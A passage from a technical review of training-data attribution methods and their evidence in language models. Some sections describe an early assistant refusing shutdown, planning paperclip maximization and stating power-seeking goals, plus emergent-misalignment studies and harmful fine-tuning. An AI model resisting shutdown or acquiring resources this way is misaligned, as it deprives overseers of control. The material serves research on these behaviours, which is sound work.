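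They then averaged the change in loss over the seeds for 487 query texts and compared it with two estimators, LoGRA and their own LoRIF. Like TrackStar, both compress gradients with random projections and correct for curvature. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.365 for LoGRA and 0.397 for LoRIF. The estimates therefore contain some information about leave-one-out effects but get much of the order wrong. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds. The confidence intervals, about ±0.012, reflect only the choice of queries, not the choice of the 50 sequences.

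The experiment has two limitations as a test of concentration. The top 1 percent of 1,024 sequences is about ten, and a random sample of 50 will include on average only half of one, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of lower-scoring sequences. A rank correlation also does not depend on the size of the scores, so cubing every score would leave it unchanged but greatly increase the top sequences' share of the total.

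A further experiment by Li, Le and colleagues does test the top of the ranking. They went back to the full set of 232,585 sequences, deleted the highest-ranked ones for each of ten queries, and retrained. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

| Sequences deleted | Rise in perplexity, LoRIF ranking | Rise in perplexity, LoGRA ranking |
|---|---|---|
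| Top 128 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 percent | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| Top 10 percent | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| Top 25 percent | 13.11 | 12.71 |

Deleting the top 1 percent caused more than a fifth as much damage as deleting the top 25 percent. Larger deletions also shorten the training, which accounts for part of the damage in the lower rows, so the true concentration is probably greater. However, the test used only ten queries and measured the effects of deleting groups of sequences, not single ones.

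Li, Le and colleagues also compared more estimators by retraining GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of the data and checking how well the summed scores of the sequences in each half predicted the loss on each query. EK-FAC did best, with a correlation of 0.39, followed by LoRIF at 0.34, LoGRA at 0.31 and TrackStar at 0.26. Plain gradient products reached only 0.06. RepSim, which clearly did best in the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, scored 0.01. The two results are compatible if RepSim is good at finding examples that resemble the query but poor at predicting what retraining would change. Such retraining was impractical for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so Li, Le and colleagues measured the effect of one extra training step instead.

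### Errors from the optimizer

Trajectory-based methods, another family of estimators, replay the record of a training run and track a document's effect through every later update. They should be able to capture effects that a calculation on the finished model misses. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods against exact reruns that omit one example from a single update and keep everything else the same, so noise between runs has little effect on the comparison.

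The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. The existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues built AdamW into the formula, the rank correlation between its estimates and the reruns rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried. For their largest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

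The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps between the document and the end of training. Pretraining is long and uses comparatively large steps, so estimates are likely to be worst for documents read early. EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues used it, does not follow the training run or account for AdamW's running averages. These results do not show whether the errors make influence look more or less concentrated.

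### Which way each error pushes

Noise alone can make influence look concentrated. If every score were noise drawn from a bell curve around zero, discarding the negative scores, as Grosse and colleagues did, would leave the top 1 percent of all sequences with about 6.7 percent of the positive total. If one sequence in a hundred also had a gradient ten times as long as the rest, still unrelated to the query, that share would rise to about 13 percent. The eight shares that Grosse and colleagues measured ranged from 12 to 52 percent. The lowest could therefore arise without any real concentration, but noise could produce the highest only if the gradients were far more unequal in length.

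The known sources of error push in different directions:

| Source of error | Effect on top share | Effect on largest single influence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding negative influence | Too low, relative to the net total | None | The total keeps small positive scores that negative ones would cancel |
| Unusually large gradients | Probably too high | Probably too high | Scores grow in proportion to the gradient, while AdamW limits the actual step |
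| Scaling gradients to unit length | Probably too low | Cannot be measured | Scaling erases real differences in strength |
| Scanning a sample of the corpus | Too low if the tail is heavy | Too low | A sample usually misses the rarest, most influential texts |
| Scoring only some layers | Unknown | Unknown | The other layers may add to a score or cancel it |
| Ignoring fine-tuning | Too low for behavior learned there | Too low for behavior learned there | Each example carries far more weight in a small data set |
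| Random error in scores | Unknown | Probably too high | The top score among millions often owes its place to a lucky error |

Negative influence is at least partly real. When Li, Le and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked 1 percent of sequences, perplexity on the queries fell by 0.6 to 0.7. But subtracting negative scores from positive ones can bring the net total close to zero, which makes the top share meaningless.

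**Large gradients** can distort a document's score when the model assigns very low probability to a few of its tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent, which looks like diffuse influence. But the scores partly reflected function words and isolated outlier tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead trained the model against about 2 percent of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The two results are not directly comparable, because training against tokens is a stronger intervention than deleting them. Still, they suggest that a cause concentrated in a few passages can look diffuse when whole documents are scored.

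Scaling gradients to unit length prevents outliers with large gradients from dominating, but Nguyen and colleagues consider the resulting measure, the cosine between gradients, overconfident. In their digit experiment, its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the true effects. They argue that an estimate should not be more stable than the quantity it estimates.

Sampling tends to make influence look less concentrated than it is, especially when the distribution has a heavy tail. With the power-law exponent of 2.28 that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the refusal query, about 3 percent of all influence comes from texts so rare that a scan of 5 million would probably miss them. Such a scan would typically give a top share of 35 percent when the true share is 37 percent. With the exponent of 2.1, those rare texts hold about a quarter of all influence, and the scan would typically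 give 55 percent when the true share is 66 percent. These estimates assume that the fitted power law holds for the whole corpus.

Omitting fine-tuning data may be the most serious gap for explaining how a deployed assistant behaves. When Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, the model still answered 90 percent of harmful requests. A scan of the pretraining corpus would attribute those answers to web pages and never score the 20 examples.

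### What holds under several estimators

There is good evidence that influence is spread unevenly across the training data. EK-FAC scores show this, and so does retraining after deleting data selected with LoRIF and LoGRA. The retraining evidence comes from one small model, but it does not depend on the size of any estimated score.

The numerical evidence that no single pretraining document dominates an ordinary completion comes from one estimator, EK-FAC, the only one that has produced values in nats for large models. Grosse and colleagues' search for copied wording also supports the claim without relying on an estimator, but both checks could miss a document that contributed only an idea.

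The range of 12 to 52 percent, the power-law exponents and the ceiling of 1 nat all depend on EK-FAC. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* also uses EK-FAC, so its power laws are not independent confirmation. TrackStar's scaled scores cannot serve as a check either. A direct test would be to delete the top 1 percent of EK-FAC's ranking, retrain over many seeds, and compare the damage with that of deleting a random 1 percent. This is feasible on GPT-2 small, where EK-FAC took about 20 hours to score all 487 queries.

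## Facts compared with reasoning

The eight queries that Grosse and colleagues used are too few to show whether concentration depends on the kind of task. A model can learn the height of Mount Everest only from texts that state it. It could work out (7 − 4) × 7 by recalling each step from a text, or by applying a procedure learned from other arithmetic problems. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, compares the two kinds of task. In a blog post about the work (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), Laura Ruis writes that she had expected models to recall answers and found the opposite.

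Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, both small by the standards of 2026. The models were trained on the same data. The researchers drew six documents at random from each batch of that data, 5 million documents of 512 tokens each in total, and scored them with EK-FAC. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them incorrectly, and 40 reasoning questions. Each model's reasoning questions used two templates, each filled with 20 sets of numbers. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, and the 35B model solved linear equations. Fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers, but the scores cover only pretraining data.

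### Influence per nat

A worked solution is much longer than the name of a mountain, so raw influences on the two are hard to compare. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each influence by the information content of the completion:

$$\text{influence per nat}(z_m) = \frac{\text{influence}(z_m)}{-\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt};\theta)}.$$

An influence of 0.1 nats becomes 0.0025 for a completion that contains 40 nats and 0.02 for one that contains 5.

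By this measure, individual documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts. Total influence per nat was usually lower for reasoning questions at every depth of the ranking, and it varied less from one question to the next. Both differences were larger for the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason and rely less on each one.

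Completion length is one of two features of the design that could produce part of this result. A document can make some tokens of a completion more likely and others less likely, and these effects partly cancel in the total. If their signs were random, the total would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, while information content grows in proportion to that number. A 100-token solution would then score 2.5 times lower per nat than a 16-token answer, even if the typical effect on a token were the same. The control questions fit this explanation. They resemble the real ones but include the answer in the prompt, as in "There are 21 kids in the bus. How many kids are in the bus?" They require neither recall nor reasoning and often have short answers, and their influence per nat was also much higher and more variable than that of the reasoning questions. A high score is therefore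 not a reliable sign that a model is recalling a fact.

The other is the choice of questions. The factual questions range from Shakespeare to flies, while the reasoning questions are 20 near-copies of each of two templates. One would expect less variation among near-copies, regardless of how the model solves them.

### A procedure shared across questions

The slope questions give the clearest evidence of a shared procedure. The slope of a line through $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ is

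$$\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}.$$

The 35B model correctly calculated the slope between (94, 62) and (95, 19) as −43/1 = −43, and the slope between (90, 20) and (94, 64) as 44/4 = 11. The numbers have little in common, but a document that helped with one slope usually helped with the other. Across the 5 million documents, the influences on the two completions had a correlation of 0.89.

Factual questions showed almost no such overlap, with an average correlation of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. To rule out superficial resemblance, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* takes the highest correlation between any question of a given type and any question of another kind, and counts how many pairs within the type exceed it:

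| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 (73%) |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 (44%) |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 (18%) |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 (0.6%) |
| Facts | 35B | none of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial features can mostly explain the correlations for linear equations, which the 35B model could solve reliably only when $x$ was positive. Formatting also affects the correlations for slope questions. Two with the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one solution had fewer line breaks.

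These correlations are less informative about the documents than they seem. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two queries, and let $C$ be the average of $dd^{\top}$ over the gradients $d$ of all documents. By the influence formula, the scores for the two queries vary together in proportion to

$$g_1^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,C\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_2.$$

For a language model, $C$ is roughly proportional to $G$, so if the damping is small, the expression reduces to about $g_1^{\top}G^{-1}g_2$. This measures how closely the two query gradients align after correcting for curvature. A high correlation therefore means that the two completions depend on the same parameters. This is good evidence that the model handles both slopes in the same way, but the correlation would be high whatever the documents contained.

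When Ruis and colleagues read the documents, they found explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. Of the 20 such documents they identified, 13 give equations and 7 contain code, including a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. The same few documents came up repeatedly, with eight of them accounting for 51 appearances for the 35B model.

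Code was overrepresented more generally. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, those from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common as chance would predict for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B model. For factual questions, Wikipedia was overrepresented by a factor of five or six. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely and among the top documents for the control questions, so these counts do not show that adding code to the training data improves reasoning.

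### Where the answers rank

If a model recalls an answer, texts that contain the answer should rank high. Ruis and colleagues searched for answers in the top 500 documents for each question, or 0.01 percent of the sample. A larger model, Command R+, flagged possible answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. Before ranking the documents, they divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to reduce noise, so this ranking differs from the one used for the influence totals.

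For the factual questions that the models answered correctly, the researchers found the answer in the documents they examined for 55 percent with the 7B model (11 of 20) and 30 percent with the 35B model (6 of 20). For the reasoning questions, they found it for 7.4 percent with the 7B model (two of 27) and none with the 35B model, even though they accepted a solution whose steps were in separate documents. The difference between the two factual figures is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because only 16 of the questions were the same and the 35B model was asked more obscure ones, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened.

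The answer to the Mount Everest question appeared in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. The top document was a list of trivia questions that included almost the same question. One of the two arithmetic successes depended on a worksheet containing 5 − 3 = 2, which ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But the worksheet was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which do not involve that subtraction. It probably ranked high because it shows how to work through brackets.

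The sample did contain answers to reasoning steps, but lower in the ranking. A wider search found them outside the top 500 documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. One complete solution was split between two documents, ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351 out of 5 million. The second was near the bottom, among the documents that made the completion less likely.

This is the most direct evidence against recall, but it is weaker because Ruis and colleagues scored the whole solution, and most of its tokens are words such as "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document containing 5 + 4 = 9 could strongly affect the token "9" and still rank low for the whole solution. In a factual answer, the fact makes up a larger part of the completion. Scoring only the calculated numbers would make the comparison fairer.

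### Steeper power laws for reasoning

In one contrary result, the highest-ranked documents for the 35B model accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, although each document had a smaller effect per nat on reasoning.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* fits a straight line to the top 500 influences for each query, plotted against rank on log-log axes. A slope of $-\beta$ means that the influence of the document at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. Among questions that the 35B model answered correctly, $\beta$ averaged 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts. For the 7B model, the averages were 0.36 and 0.34 on correct answers, and the difference disappeared when wrong answers were included.

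The gap is small in practice. At $\beta = 0.36$, the top 50 documents hold about 22 percent of the influence of the top 500, compared with 20 percent at 0.32. The statistical test for the gap gives a p-value below 0.05 for the 35B model's correct answers, but it treats each question as an independent observation. Many of the slope questions have nearly the same ranking, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions.

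The gap between these slopes and the earlier measurements is larger. A document's rank is proportional to the fraction of documents with higher influence, so a rank slope of $\beta$ corresponds to a density exponent of $1+1/\beta$. The slopes of 0.36 and 0.32 correspond to density exponents of 3.8 and 4.1, while Grosse and colleagues reported exponents between 2.1 and 2.57. In the Cohere models, the top document has about 9 times the influence of the 500th. With an exponent of 2.28, it would have about 130 times the influence. If Grosse and colleagues' exponents did follow their printed formula, they would correspond to rank slopes of 0.39 to 0.48, and much of the discrepancy would disappear.

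Ruis and colleagues offer two explanations for the steeper slopes. First, a model may need to see a fact many times before it memorizes it, which would spread the influence over many documents. As evidence, they note that the answer to a factual question often appeared several times in the top 500. Second, most of the pretraining data is web pages and news, which are more likely to help with facts than with mathematics, so useful documents may continue further down a factual ranking.

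The result could also be due to noise. The steepest slope, 0.45, was for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and the most influential document for that question was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but irrelevant documents appeared more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B model's. Ruis and colleagues reply that noise should affect factual and reasoning questions equally, but real influences are smaller for reasoning, so random errors of the same size would more easily push a few documents far above the rest.

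### Whether the important documents were missing

Like Grosse and colleagues' scan, this sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed the most influential texts. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open the opposite conclusion, that reasoning depends on documents so rare that the sample contained none of them.

They consider this unlikely because the top documents are visibly relevant and because many answers to reasoning steps appeared in the sample without being influential. The second reason is strong for arithmetic, because a step such as 5 + 4 = 9 must occur very often in any large corpus. It is weaker for slopes and linear equations, for which they found only three such steps outside the top 500.

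Their second argument is that influences correlate strongly across questions of the same type. If two query gradients point in almost the same direction, a missing document that mattered greatly for one question would usually matter for the other too, so it would be about slopes in general. But a correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation unshared, and the influence of a text that helps only with particular numbers would appear in that fifth.

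The third argument is that control questions do not show the same pattern. This rules out some superficial explanations, but it is not evidence about documents outside the sample.

The fitted power law gives a rough estimate of what the sample misses. If it held for a corpus a thousand times as large, the most influential document would typically be about 12 times as influential as the top one in the sample for a reasoning question, and about 9 times for a factual question. The sample therefore misses some influence in both cases, but this would reverse the comparison only if reasoning depended on documents far above the fitted line. That seems implausible for sums with small numbers, but more plausible for difficult problems, which this study did not cover.

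### Evidence from training experiments

None of these rankings shows what would happen if the documents were gone. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes deletion tests, but on fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on two sets of reading questions, DROP and RACE. They then deleted the examples that ranked highest for 50 test items and fine-tuned again, five times per condition. The largest deletions gave these results:

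| Data set | Examples deleted | Measure | Random deletion | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 300 of 4,656 | Perplexity (higher means more damage) | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | Accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

EK-FAC estimates how training examples affect log-probability, but the examples it identified also mattered for accuracy. On the Wikipedia text, deleting the top 50 examples did more than 40 percent as much damage as deleting the top 300. However, the tests do not compare facts with reasoning or involve pretraining.

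Later fine-tuning experiments support the idea that models learn procedures from texts that describe them. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on instructions, such as a program's source code, without examples of the instructions being carried out. The models could then execute the procedures, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the prompt.

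It is less clear whether documents about one kind of reasoning help with another. Ruis and colleagues saw no sign of this between their mathematical tasks. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, did find it in fine-tuning data. Code examples had sizable influence on mathematics and mathematical examples on code, though examples from the same field had the most. Hard mathematics problems helped with both, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. When they changed the mix accordingly and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 20 percent. The gain is only three problems out of 30, so chance could explain much of it. On a programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 33.8 to 35.3 percent. Their influence scores are averages over 100 correct answers, so they do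 not show how concentrated the influence on any one solution was.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested how concentrated influence was during pretraining, using models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They studied induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, these heads make B more likely after the next A. Like the slope calculation, this procedure is general and works for any A and B. The samples' influence on the heads followed a power law, and the top 10 percent of training samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Repetitive LaTeX and XML files ranked especially high. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads while they were forming, whereas removing the same number at random had almost no effect. The heads still eventually reached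 about the same strength without the influential samples. In another run, they developed to some extent even when the researchers excluded 95 percent of the samples at random.

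## Larger models and thematically related text

A web page that explains how to calculate a slope can influence a model's answer to a slope problem even if the two share no numbers and few words. Grosse and colleagues report that this kind of influence becomes more common as models grow. They call it more abstract because the document and the query share a theme, a procedure or a situation instead of a string of words. Anthropic describes this as perhaps the most striking trend in the study. If the trend is real, a wider range of texts can affect an answer in a larger model, because far more documents share a theme with the answer than share a phrase with it.

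### The same queries at two sizes

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all share short strings of words with the query but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is about the appointment of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. Another is about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing".

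For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks the departing crew why they cannot stay. In the next most influential, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake. A third sequence, which Grosse and colleagues found by searching for shared words, is a comic dialogue among the organs of a chronically ill person. The researchers see a common theme in these texts, the wish to go on living or operating when the end may be near.

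Most of the other queries show a similar contrast:

| Query | Sequence shown for 810 million | Sequence shown for 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom", as the answer does | An article on how to design a cleaning robot's objectives |
| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about the clips that held an elevator | A calculation of the average number of friends among four girls |
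| A comic answer about Canada's prime minister | A note on a Grammy nomination for Nickelback, a band that the answer mentions | A satire in which villages on a Scottish island set up borders after Brexit |
| A binary search with obscured variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search in another programming language |
| A plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper", over and over | An essay on machines that might hide a motive for self-preservation |
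| An assistant's statement of its goals | Tips for a Minecraft server, with advice to gather resources and survive | An essay on why a machine might disable its off switch |
| How economists measure inflation | A textbook passage that names the Consumer Price Index | A page of quiz answers that names the Consumer Price Index |

The last row is an exception. For simple factual queries, the top 100 sequences often contain the information needed for the answer at every model size. A phrase such as "Consumer Price Index" is itself the fact, so a sequence that shares the words also shares the meaning.

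The comic answer provides the broadest evidence because Grosse and colleagues describe 50 sequences for each model. The user claims to have a condition that reverses the meaning of what he reads, and he asks for false information. The assistant replies that Justin Bieber is prime minister. All of the small model's top 50 sequences contain distinctive words from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

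### Limits of the comparison

Grosse and colleagues did not always show sequences of the same rank. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they show the second-ranked sequence for the clips problem, the third for binary search and the fourth for paperclips. The small model's top 100 sequences for binary search also include real code, although the one shown only repeats letters. The contrast in the table is therefore sharper than in the full rankings.

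The same selection makes it hard to interpret the lower influences shown for the large model. Establishing a trend would require comparing sequences of the same rank for many queries at all four model sizes. Even then, a lower influence would not show that a model generalizes more abstractly, because a word-for-word copy of the opening line of *Anna Karenina* also had very little influence.

A filter also affects which sequences appear. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences often looked irrelevant when almost all of their influence came from a few tokens. If $a$ is the list of the influences of a sequence's tokens, they calculate

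$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

and treat the sequence as spurious if the ratio exceeds 2/3. When $k$ tokens have equal influence and the rest have none, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The filter therefore removes sequences that depend on about two tokens or fewer, which are the purest cases of word overlap. Grosse and colleagues do not know whether these sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the influence is real, the filtered rankings look more thematic than they should.

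Whether a text is thematically related to a query is also a matter of judgment. A theme as broad as the wish to survive fits many texts, and it loosely fits the dialogue among organs, in which one voice asks whether they could just stop breathing. For seven queries, Grosse and colleagues had crowdworkers summarize the top few sequences at each model size and interpret their relationship to the query. The workers, who did not know where the sequences came from, found most of them relevant. But asking workers to interpret a relationship implies that one exists. In a stricter test, readers would try to pick out the influential sequences from a set that also included random ones.

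Even if the contrast is real, it does not necessarily mean that the larger model generalizes differently. A large model may already predict a common phrase such as "a race to the bottom" so well that another example adds almost nothing, while a small model can still learn much from it. Texts that only share phrases with the query would then rank lower for the large model, and thematically related texts would rank higher even if their own influence had not grown.

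### English texts and translated queries

Translating queries provides a test that doesn't require anyone to judge relevance. Grosse and colleagues used two queries, the refusal to be shut down and the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. For each model size, they found the ten English sequences that most influenced the English query, then measured how much those sequences influenced its Korean and Turkish translations. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew gradually with model size and was clearly visible in the 52-billion-parameter model. English and Korean share hardly any words, so word overlap cannot explain this.

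The comparison for the refusal query is slightly biased against the small model. Its ten sequences ranked high because they shared English phrases with the query, so there was little reason to expect them to matter in Korean. The water query is a better test because its top sequences are more likely to state the fact for models of every size.

The small model may also have been poor at Korean and Turkish. To make a Korean sentence more probable, such a model would mostly have to learn Korean spelling and grammar, which an English text cannot teach. The experiment is good evidence that larger models connect what they learn in different languages, but weaker evidence that they rely more on themes within a single language.

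### Differences between layers

EK-FAC calculates influence layer by layer, so Grosse and colleagues could examine where in the network it arises. Averaged over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries, influence on the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers (closest to the input) to the highest (closest to the prediction). But influence on memorized quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics, code and translation in the middle ones. For role-playing queries, most of the influence was in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest.

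They then ranked the top 10,000 sequences again, using one third of the layers at a time. For the assistant's statement of its goals, the top sequence in the upper layers is a passage about business organizations that need to "survive and thrive", a phrase from the assistant's answer. In the lower layers, it is an article on fake video that uses the word "superintelligent". In the middle layers, it is the essay about the off switch. For the inflation query, the upper and lower layers give texts about the Consumer Price Index, and the middle layers give an overview of economic indicators that doesn't include the term.

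A single model can therefore have both kinds of influence, and its overall ranking mixes them. The pattern across layers was roughly the same in the small model but less consistent. An estimator that examines only the last layer, as many earlier ones did to save computation, would probably miss much of the thematic influence.

### Role-playing as imitation

In three of the queries, an early version of Anthropic's assistant talks like a dangerous AI. It refuses to be shut down in one, plans to make paperclips until resources run out in another, and states in the third that its goal is to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For the paperclip plan and the statement of goals, the 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences are almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many discuss the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a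 trivial goal no matter the harm. For the refusal, the top sequences are mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant imitates characters and behavior that the training data portrays or describes. They found no near-identical sentences in the data, so they think the imitation is highly abstract.

They also consider whether the model might instead be planning, for example by working out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goals. If it were, they would expect texts about complex plans to rank high, but they saw none that did. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a model could learn to plan from many texts, none of which would stand out. They prefer imitation because it explains the results without assuming a more complex ability.

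Another problem with this inference is that the query measures the probability of the assistant's exact words, including "I enjoy living and learning". Stories about the wish to live make such words more probable, whatever led the model to refuse. One could come closer to measuring the decision itself by finding which texts influence the difference in log-probability between the refusal and an equally fluent answer that consents.

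The scores leave out fine-tuning, so they can suggest where the model learned about such characters but cannot explain why the assistant adopted the role.

### Reversed word order

Word order places a surprising limit on abstraction. For the query about the first American president, the top sequences consistently mention the office before the name.

Grosse and colleagues investigated this with invented facts that the model could not already know. They wrote sequences that were not in the training set and calculated what influence each would have on "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with only the name counting as the completion:

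- Rewording the sentence preserved its influence, as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last.
- Changing the meaning reduced the influence.
- Putting the name first also reduced the influence. Deleting the office from this reversed sentence then made no further difference, so the influence that remained came from the name alone.

The same pattern appeared for an invented substance, "gleem", and for translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. The same content with the Mandarin first had an influence of 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone had 0.020. Adding the English therefore raised the influence by about 0.096 when it came before the Mandarin, but by only 0.010 when it came after. The effect was similar at different model sizes.

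Grosse and colleagues propose that this happens because the lower layers process words the model has already read, while the upper layers predict the next word. "George Washington was the first President" trains the lower layers to represent Washington and the upper layers to predict the office, but answering the query requires the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict Washington. They caution that models might still learn to connect the two orders during training in ways that this local calculation misses.

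Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that surface features drive influence more than meaning does. This is accurate for most of the sequences shown for the small model, for the large model's lower and upper layers, and for word order, but it omits the study's main finding about model size. Grosse and colleagues' statement that larger models "consistently" generalize more abstractly is also too broad, since simple factual queries are an exception and the evidence comes from few examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and medium, which are smaller than the 810-million-parameter model, so they had good reason to expect surface features to matter in their own experiments.

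### Traits and texts

A researcher who wants to explain a trait, such as malice, usually has to start from a particular text that shows it. Ordinary influence functions account for all of that text's properties, not just the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

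Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions. When they asked it how to take revenge on someone, the model recommended an illegal weapon and commented on identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. They then grouped the influential training examples by topic, and the leading topics by ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

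Their alternative replaces the log-probability in the influence formula with

$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the list of activations in one layer when the model reads the query, and $v$ is a direction in which the activations move when the model behaves maliciously. A training example then has a high influence if it would push the activations in that direction. The leading topics now included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

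This contrast comes from a single answer. Kowal and colleagues also note that their top topic scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top topic under ordinary influence. That ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in log-probability.

The ordinary result is not necessarily a mistake either, since many tokens in this answer belonged to legal language. The result shows what made this text more probable, which is different from what made the model malicious.

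Ordinary influence functions did better when tested by retraining. Kowal and colleagues took four data sets, each an equal mix of good and bad examples, removed the highest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the examples that ordinary influence functions identified made the model less malicious, though the new method worked better. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make the model more malicious than training on all of them, so a small part of the fine-tuning data had a disproportionate effect.

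### Where a persona comes from

Fine-tuning may only strengthen a character that the model learned from pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for the sources of such characters using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text.

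A study of four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters found features that controlled misaligned behavior. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored version of itself. Artificially strengthening this feature in a well-behaved model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

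Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, and accounts that present harm as self-defense. Many came from blogs, opinion pages and fan sites. The texts that activated features related to sarcasm covered widely varying subjects and shared only a mocking tone.

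These documents resemble the science fiction and essays that Grosse and colleagues found, but they are web documents used as a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers have not published. Activation also differs from influence, since a villain's monologue may activate a feature strongly even if the model has nothing left to learn from it.

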